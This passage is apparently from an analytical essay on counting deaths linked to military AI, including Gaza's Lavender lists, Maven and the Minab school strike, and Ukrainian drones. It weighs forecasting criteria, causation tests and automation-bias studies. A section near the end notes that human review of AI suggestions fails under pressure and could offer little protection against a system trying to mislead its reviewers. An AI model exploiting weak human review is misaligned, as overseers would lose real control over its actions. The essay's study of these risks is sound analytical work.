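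The arms race is also under way, at least between Russia and Ukraine. But cheap piloted drones spread before autonomous ones did and became as common as the Kalashnikov.

There is no well-documented public case of the worst predictions coming true, in which terrorists use drones that select their own victims or an army uses them to pick out an ethnic group. Such a killing might be hard to recognise from wreckage, so the lack of cases is only moderate evidence that none has happened.

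The letter's definition of autonomous weapons also left out most of the deaths that people now connect with military AI. It covered weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and it excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones when humans make all the targeting decisions. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were cruise missiles, and a person apparently approved the strike. In Gaza the army dropped ordinary bombs from crewed aircraft. The signatories were worried about software inside the weapon, but in both places the software was used earlier, in making the target list.

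Later warnings focused on scale. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill people. Russell argued that a weapon that needs no operator is scalable. Launching 10,000 piloted drones at once takes roughly 10,000 pilots, but a few people could launch as many autonomous drones as they could buy. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that some armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify, because they could do harm on a comparable scale and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

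No swarm has killed people on that scale. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew in a group of only about six. Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine, but the armies achieved this by training many pilots, and Russell expected autonomy to remove the need for them. His argument has therefore had no real test yet. If drones become able to select targets reliably on their own, the number of pilots will no longer limit the number of attacks, and what he warned about could happen quite suddenly.

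None of these authors predicted a number of deaths by a particular year, so they cannot be scored as forecasters. They were right that military use would be an early way for AI to be involved in killing, which someone who relied only on the large-catastrophe questions would have missed.

### The four cases against the questions

A case can fail to meet a forecasting question's criteria because too few people died or because AI was not the right kind of cause. More deaths of the same kind could change the answer to "yes" only if the number of deaths was the sole problem.

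| Question | Gaza | Al-Qaim | Minab | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot: over 10,000 deaths in three days | Size: the deaths were spread over years | Size: one named victim | Size: 157 deaths | Size: too few deaths in any three days |
| Escalating warning shots: 10,000 deaths, then 100,000 | Size at the second stage; probably also cause, because of "post-2022 developments" | Size | Size | Cause: the clarification excludes AI drones |
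| Manifold: 100 deaths or $1 billion | "Single event" rules out the campaign; the largest strikes were intended | Size | Large enough, but probably fails on cause: AI only recommended the target | Size: "single event" |
| Manifold: 1,000 deaths | Possible, if the strikes are a "clearly linked chain" and AI is "a primary cause" | Size | Size | Possible, on the same two conditions |
| Manifold: 1 million deaths | Size, and cause: AI as a tool in war | Size and cause | Size and cause | Size, and usually cause |
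| Tournament and Metaculus: 10 per cent of humanity | Size | Size | Size | Size |

The entries for size use deaths because there are no good figures for the damage in particular three-day periods. These entries are far below the threshold for the warning-shot question. About 15,000 people had died in Gaza by the truce of late November 2023, an average of fewer than 1,000 every three days. In Ukraine, the high figure for June 2026 is nearly 30,000 soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones, including drones that pilots steered by hand. That would be about 3,000 casualties every three days.

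Al-Qaim involved too few deaths to count under any of the questions, so every answer in its column would still be no even if the missing records about Maven showed that software had chosen the car.

Minab is also below every threshold of 1,000 deaths or more. Even if investigators concluded that Maven was the main cause of the strike, it would not count as a warning shot for the forecasters of 2023. The strike meets only the threshold of the market set at 100 deaths. At $10 million a death, the 157 victims come to $1.57 billion, well over that market's limit, so its creator would have to decide whether AI caused the deaths. The operators intended to hit the building but did not know it was a school, and an old database entry might have led to the same strike without Maven. On the present evidence, "no" is the more natural answer, though a published finding that Maven had caused the strike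 would make it a hard case.

Whether deaths from AI drones in Ukraine would count depends on the question's wording. They would not meet the two-stage question's requirement on cause, however many there were. They might count in the market on 1,000 deaths, because its rules mention weapons and its creator is willing to add up deaths from a fleet. Somebody would still have to publish a credible finding that AI was a primary cause of at least 1,000 of the deaths, and neither army has released the figures needed for that.

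Gaza comes closest to a "yes" today. The rules of the 1,000-death market do not require the deaths to happen after the market opened, so the bombing of 2023 could count. But the market's creator would have to accept thousands of separate strikes as one linked chain, and a suitable source would have to name AI as a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths. The closest evidence to such a finding is +972 Magazine's estimate that Lavender's decisions led to thousands of deaths, which no official body has confirmed.

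## The cases compared: what each test counts and whether the exclusions hold

Thousands of deaths in the four cases probably pass at least one of the five tests, but none clearly passes all of them. The deaths of three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia come closest.

| Test | Gaza | Al-Qaim | Minab | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Yes, where the army used its AI lists | Unknown for this strike | Yes, according to Bloomberg's sources | Yes, if the drone steered itself |
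| But-for | Probably yes for many strikes on junior militants | Unknown | Doubtful | Often yes for the hit, less often for the death |
| Autonomy | No, unless a 20-second check is too short to be meaningful | Probably no | Probably no | No for target lock; probably yes for Zaporizhzhia |
| Unintended harm | Yes for people listed by mistake; no for intended targets | Depends on how the software classified the car | Arguably yes | Usually no; yes for Zaporizhzhia |
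| Primary cause | No | No | Not unless the inquiry says so | No for soldiers; possibly for Zaporizhzhia |

When a pilot steers a drone by hand and kills a soldier, the death fails all five tests, even though drones as a group now use a lot of AI. The tests are least useful for al-Rawi's case, because nobody outside the American military knows what the software did that night, and the military says it doesn't know either.

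The involvement test gives the largest numbers. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, nearly everyone killed in those strikes counts under this test, including people the United States would have attacked in any war. A March letter released by the Office of Senator Peters (2026) cites a human rights group's count of more than 1,245 civilians killed in the whole war by 10 March. That figure can't be used as the number killed in Maven-supported strikes, because Israel was also bombing Iran.

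The autonomy test counts almost no deaths. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But according to a news report from the same month, ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use on the battlefield. Both can be right if the Red Cross thinks armies are using such weapons but cannot confirm a particular attack. Ukrainian drone makers give a practical reason for the small number of cases. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

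The primary-cause test depends on who has made a finding, which headlines don't reliably show. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's report on the unpublished review. Its headline names only AI as a cause, but its text lists overreliance on AI as one of several. Civilian accidents often lead to lawsuits in which a court has to decide what went wrong. Such a lawsuit is unlikely over Maven because, as Crootof explains, American military contractors are protected from product liability. A death from military software can therefore fail the test only because no authority has had to rule on it.

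### Counting excess deaths

The but-for test is hard to apply to a single strike, but for a whole campaign it is a subtraction. Let N₁ be the number of strikes with AI and k₁ the average number of deaths per strike. Let N₀ and k₀ be the same quantities for the campaign that would have taken place without AI. The number of excess deaths is then:

N₁k₁ − N₀k₀ = (N₁ − N₀)k₀ + N₁(k₁ − k₀)

The first term on the right is the effect of volume, the additional deaths that occur because AI allows more strikes. The second is the effect of AI on the number of deaths per strike, which is negative if the software makes strikes more precise.

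Suppose an army carries out 5,000 AI-assisted strikes that kill an average of 2.5 people each. Without AI, it would have carried out 2,000 strikes, each killing three people.

| Campaign | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 5,000 | 2.5 | 12,500 |
| Without AI, if it had limited the army to fewer strikes | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Without AI, if the army had struck as often anyway | 5,000 | 3 | 15,000 |

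The involvement test counts all 12,500 deaths, and the autonomy test counts none if a person meaningfully approved each strike. The but-for test counts 6,500, because the extra 3,000 strikes add 9,000 deaths and the greater precision prevents 2,500.

If the army would have carried out 5,000 strikes anyway, AI changed only their precision, and the but-for count is minus 2,500, meaning that the software prevented 2,500 deaths overall. The count becomes positive if the army would have carried out fewer than about 4,167 strikes without AI. Nobody can observe how many it would have carried out, so two people could agree on every recorded death and still disagree about whether AI caused or prevented thousands of deaths.

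The public argument follows the same split. The Israeli army's claim that its tools have reduced civilian harm is about deaths per strike. Albergotti, whose article mostly defends AI over Minab, is concerned with volume, warning that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". Both claims can be true, since a campaign can kill fewer people per strike and still kill more in total.

A negative total also doesn't mean that AI killed nobody. In the version where it saves 2,500 lives, the software might have caused 1,000 deaths by wrongly listing people whom the army would otherwise have left alone, while its precision spared 3,500 others. The formula measures whether the AI made the campaign deadlier, which matters for policy, but it can't identify the people who died because of the AI, which a register of victims would have to do.

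Courts have faced this problem when a drug or chemical raises the rate of a disease that also occurs without it. Some American courts accept that the substance probably caused a particular patient's illness if it at least doubled the risk. In the example, 12,500 deaths are slightly more than double the 6,000 expected without AI, so by that rule AI would probably have caused any given death. But if the army would have managed 2,100 strikes without AI instead of 2,000, the expected toll would be 6,300. The risk would no longer have doubled, and none of the 12,500 deaths would count as AI-caused. The rule is too fragile for a war because such a small change in a hypothetical number of strikes can reverse the result for every death.

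Real campaigns are harder still because armies change their policies when they change their software. Israel loosened its rules on which people it could kill in their homes in the same weeks that it came to rely on Lavender. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Both changes would raise the number of strikes even without AI, so comparing the war in Iran with an earlier American war would wrongly attribute their effect to Maven.

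The calculation also depends on the period it covers. Faster strikes might shorten a war and save people who would have died later. There is little sign of that in Iran, where fighting continued nearly nine months after the first strikes. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former American official Steven Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, there are no lives saved later to subtract from the volume term.

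### Whether the killing would have happened anyway

The Forecasting Research Institute excluded the Ukrainian drones because similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI. That was a reasonable judgement about early 2023, when self-steering drones were rare and artillery was killing soldiers in large numbers. The reason is weaker for the same class of weapon in 2026, now that target lock is common and may turn most of a weak pilot's misses into hits. The institute's own test depends on what new AI added, which can change during a war, so a blanket exclusion written in advance can't reflect those changes.

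If applied consistently, the argument would also exclude deaths caused by self-driving cars, because human drivers kill pedestrians every day and similar deaths would plausibly have happened anyway. Yet when a self-driving car kills somebody, people call it a death from AI without first subtracting the lives that careful software has saved on other roads. Albergotti compares the two technologies and suggests that the public will judge deaths from automation differently even if the machines prove safer overall. Counting every crash death but only the net excess of military deaths sets a stricter test for the military deaths.

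A good reply is that a particular pedestrian would almost certainly have lived if the car had not been there, whereas a soldier whom one drone misses may die from the next shell. The chance that something else would have killed the person is much higher at the front. It is lower for a junior militant at home in Gaza whose name the army would never have found by hand, and lower still for a man whom Lavender listed because he had borrowed a phone. The argument that the violence would have happened anyway is therefore strong for many soldiers in Ukraine but weak for people the software picked out by mistake.

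Software can also make mistakes that a person would not. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. The system failed to detect them when they turned somersaults, moved under a cardboard box or, in one case, imitated a tree. That system erred by missing people, but if a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter because of an equally strange error, it causes a death that has no counterpart in a campaign without AI.

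Minab raises a different difficulty, because several faults may each have been enough to produce the strike, which makes each one look less decisive. The old database entry might have led planners to the school even if Maven had never recommended it. A fuller civilian-harm team might have removed the school from the list whatever Maven proposed. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme to protect civilians, which the administration ended in 2025, would almost certainly have reduced the number of non-combatants harmed over the following year.

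Lawyers and philosophers have long known that the but-for test fails in such cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire the railway was responsible for may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have burned the property, neither passes the but-for test, which leads to the absurd result that nothing burned it. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire had been a material or substantial element in the damage.

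The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a more general rule from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Under this rule, known as the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each of the two fires counts as a cause, because each was necessary to a sufficient set that did not include the other.

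The test also requires that the set actually produced the result. At Minab, one such set would be the old record, Maven's recommendation and an officer's approval. If the officers worked from Maven's list, Maven was a cause, even if other officers working from the database would have reached the same building a day later. If they had already chosen the school from the database and Maven merely repeated it, Maven was not a cause. The dispute about Minab then depends on what happened, which might be recorded in logs, rather than on what would have happened without Maven.

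The NESS test counts too many things as causes. The missile's fuel was also a necessary element of that set, and nobody would call the strike a death from fuel. The test can show that AI was a cause even if something else would have killed the same people, but not that AI's part was large enough to be worth counting. For that, it matters whether Maven ranked the school above other sites or only copied it out.

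### When a person approves the strike

A person approved the strikes in Gaza and, as far as anyone knows, those in al-Qaim and Minab. The case for excluding deaths from such strikes is that a free human decision comes between the software and the killing. The law recognises a similar principle. Hart and Honoré argued that a later human act can break the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. If a shopkeeper sells a knife and the buyer murders someone with it, the buyer caused the death.

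The argument from human decision depends on the decision being informed, so it holds for many of the intended killings but fails for many of the mistakes. A commander who decides to bomb a junior militant at home, knowing that his family is there, has made an informed choice, and by this reasoning the death is attributable to him. An officer who approves a target because the software has wrongly identified him as a militant has not made an informed choice. His approval does not break the causal chain, just as a nurse does not break it by giving a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle.

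It would hold for the mistakes too if people reliably caught them, but experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simplified flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Half had an automated aid that was usually right but occasionally missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction in roughly two-thirds of cases, although reliable gauges showed that it was wrong.

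Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that professional airline pilots made the same kind of errors in a simulator, so expertise does not reliably prevent them. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to war. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how a particular image had been marked and decide whether to attack it. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. They reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected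 from guessing.

This task was deliberately hard, and the participants had little to rely on but a fleeting memory. A trained analyst with an hour and a recent satellite image would surely do better, but an officer with 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence may be closer to the participants than to the analyst.

People also differ in how much they defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is a problem for an army that introduces a new targeting system quickly, because many of its officers will know a little.

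These experiments show that a human approval is weak evidence of a human judgement unless the person had time, independent information and some freedom to refuse. They don't show how often officers in Gaza or at Central Command accepted a wrong target. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that approving targets "could end up just being a mere formality". The officers' accounts of Lavender suggest that approval was sometimes a formality, but nobody has published what the person who approved the Minab strike knew.

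### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The case shows how long such disputes can last even when investigators have good records. The ship's Aegis combat system was not AI in the present sense, but it tracked aircraft and displayed the results to a crew who had minutes to decide.

Crootof regards automation bias as a primary cause, because the crew trusted the mistaken fighter icon over contrary data.

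The US Navy's own investigation supports nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. By its account, they were frightened and fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and saw what they expected to see. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the computer's altitude data more.

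A third explanation is the interface. The large screens in the ship's control room did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a number on a small display and work out whether it was rising or falling. The data was correct and visible to the crew, but the design made it easy to misinterpret. Crootof gives a more recent naval example of the same problem, the 2017 USS John S. McCain accident, in which ten sailors died after a confusing navigation interface misled the crew.

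These three explanations are compatible, and each could pass the but-for test, because a correct icon, a calmer crew or a better display might each have prevented the attack and its 290 deaths. Only the primary-cause test requires choosing one of them. The American investigative report called the event "a tragic and regrettable accident", a description that does not identify a primary cause.

In both the Minab and Vincennes cases, the military already held the information that would have saved the victims. At Minab, that information was in a separate tool, and nobody has said that it appeared on the screen of the person who approved the strike. The human decision at Minab was probably less informed than the one in 1988, so it is a weaker reason to exclude the software as a cause.

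### Software that did what its users wanted

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. Feldstein said armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system that proposes 1,000 targets in a day meets that standard even if one of the targets is a school.

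Whether the harm was intended depends on how one describes it, because, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957), the same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The planners intended to destroy a particular building in Minab and did so, but as far as is known they did not intend to destroy a primary school. The unintended-harm test as worded concerns what the system did. If Maven recommended a school to officers who had asked for military sites, it did something they did not want. Minab therefore passes the test, though less clearly than a case in which a drone flies into a wall.

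The families killed alongside men correctly listed as militants in Gaza are a harder case. The army says it did not want them dead, but officers said they had accepted in advance up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Those deaths are hard to call unintended, since the army expected them and went ahead. They are better evidence of commanders' decisions than of software errors.

Excluding intended harm makes sense in a count of defects, because a strike in which targeting software worked perfectly doesn't show an engineer how to make it safer. The exclusion is much less convincing as a general rule for counting AI-caused deaths, because people don't apply it to non-military users. Incident databases include scams and deepfakes in which the AI did exactly what the criminal wanted. The Forecasting Research Institute would count deaths from a biological weapon that a terrorist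 used AI to make deadlier, although that AI would also have done what its user wanted.

The institute can defend its rule against the objection that it treats governments more gently than terrorists. The rule concerns what AI makes possible, and a terrorist group may have no other way to kill 10,000 people, whereas Russia and Ukraine have artillery. The rule treats them differently because their alternatives differ, which need not imply that killing by states is more acceptable.

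That defence works only if somebody checks the alternatives in each case. It also has the unpleasant consequence that the better armed a killer already is, the fewer of the deaths count as caused by AI. An army with enough bombs to destroy a city could use AI to choose every target and still add little to the count of AI-caused deaths. The low count may fairly reflect the difference AI made, but it isn't evidence that the army hardly used AI.

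The American reporting laws are harder to defend on this point. Their exception for lawful federal activity depends on who is acting and whether the act is legal, neither of which bears on causation. If a terrorist and an air force used the same model to find the same crowded building, AI would have contributed equally to the deaths. A state may have good constitutional reasons to exempt the air force, but those reasons concern jurisdiction. A statistic based on these laws would include only deaths that state legislators could regulate.

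### What the deaths reveal about losing control of AI

People who study the risk that advanced AI will escape human control have a different reason to exclude these deaths. Lavender had no aims of its own and did not resist its operators. A drone that follows a vehicle after its radio link fails is performing a narrow task that its designers planned. A thousand more such deaths should barely change estimates of whether a much more capable system would deceive or overpower its developers.

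This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, but it is about relevance, not cause. A forecast that says it is about loss of control can fairly make this exclusion, just as a doctor who studies infectious disease can ignore heart attacks without denying that they kill people. But it is a mistake to then cite the forecast's low total as the number of people AI has killed.

The deaths are also slightly more relevant to loss of control than the argument allows. Many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on a person who reviews what the system suggests and can refuse it. Military targeting has tested that safeguard under pressure, and the reported results are poor. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". If officers stop checking a system that ranks buildings, a formal right of refusal may be little protection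 against a system that is trying to mislead them. The results are evidence about people and institutions, but not about what advanced AI will want.

### Whether the deaths have worked as warnings

More than 100 children were killed at Minab on a single day, and people suspected early on that AI was involved. The case had most of what a warning shot seems to need. It led to letters, technical changes and more use of AI.

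Members of Congress asked about AI almost at once. On 12 March 2026, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) led a letter from more than 120 House Democrats to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They also asked what part AI had played in assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and at what point people reviewed its work. Answers to those questions would have supplied much of the evidence that the involvement and autonomy tests need. The letter from the Office of Senator Peters the same month also raised concerns about the reported use of AI to select and prioritise targets.

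By July the emphasis had shifted. A letter from Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), said that if the reported toll was right, Minab would be the largest civilian casualty incident involving the American military since 1991. It asked for the full investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat, both by 20 July. It discussed the unconnected database, the ignored warnings and the vetting of targets but never mentioned AI, so when pressure in the Senate was greatest, the strike was treated as a record-keeping scandal. The omission fitted the evidence at the time, because Bloomberg's report on excessive trust in Maven did not appear until September.

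A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was continuing. President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us." A government cannot easily treat an event as a warning about AI while its leader doubts that its forces were responsible.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the rules for refreshing old targets before an attack.

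These are sensible responses to the specific failure. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have caught the school, and it should reduce the number of deaths per strike in the formula.

The changes could also make officers trust Maven more. The experiments suggest that people check a tool less when it is usually right, and an improved Maven will be right more often. Before Minab, some officers reportedly believed that Maven already checked for outdated intelligence. It now partly does, but it still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so wrong entries can remain there. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that they were still worried about deadly errors from bad data.

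The strike did not slow the adoption of the technology either. In March, within weeks of the deaths, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that secures long-term funding. According to the commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after AI-supported strikes cause grave harm to civilians. Civilian companies have faced much harsher consequences. Albergotti notes that a single accident ended Uber's self-driving programme, and that a similar one ended General Motors' Cruise robotaxi service in San Francisco. A car company needs permission to use public roads and customers who feel safe, whereas the people most at risk from Maven live in countries that the United States is bombing and have no say in whether it continues.

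An essay on warning shots had predicted roughly this, arguing that armed forces gain too much from such systems to turn against them. One case cannot prove the prediction right, especially while the main inquiry is unpublished. But the response so far suggests that the Pentagon took Minab as a lesson about data and checking, and saw more AI as part of the remedy.

Diplomats have made some progress on autonomous weapons, though not on the kind of system that the United States used in Iran. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, decide by consensus. They met in Geneva in November 2026, where supporters of a ban or strict limits hoped to begin negotiating binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but that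 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. Some observers want supporters to start a separate process in which no single country can block the result.

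Farge mentions growing alarm over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so deaths in war have probably added some urgency. But the UN guidance that JURIST cites covers only weapons that attack without human intervention. A treaty with that scope could cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but it would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person approves each strike, however briefly. Even a binding agreement in 2028 could therefore exclude the systems linked to most of the civilian deaths in these cases.
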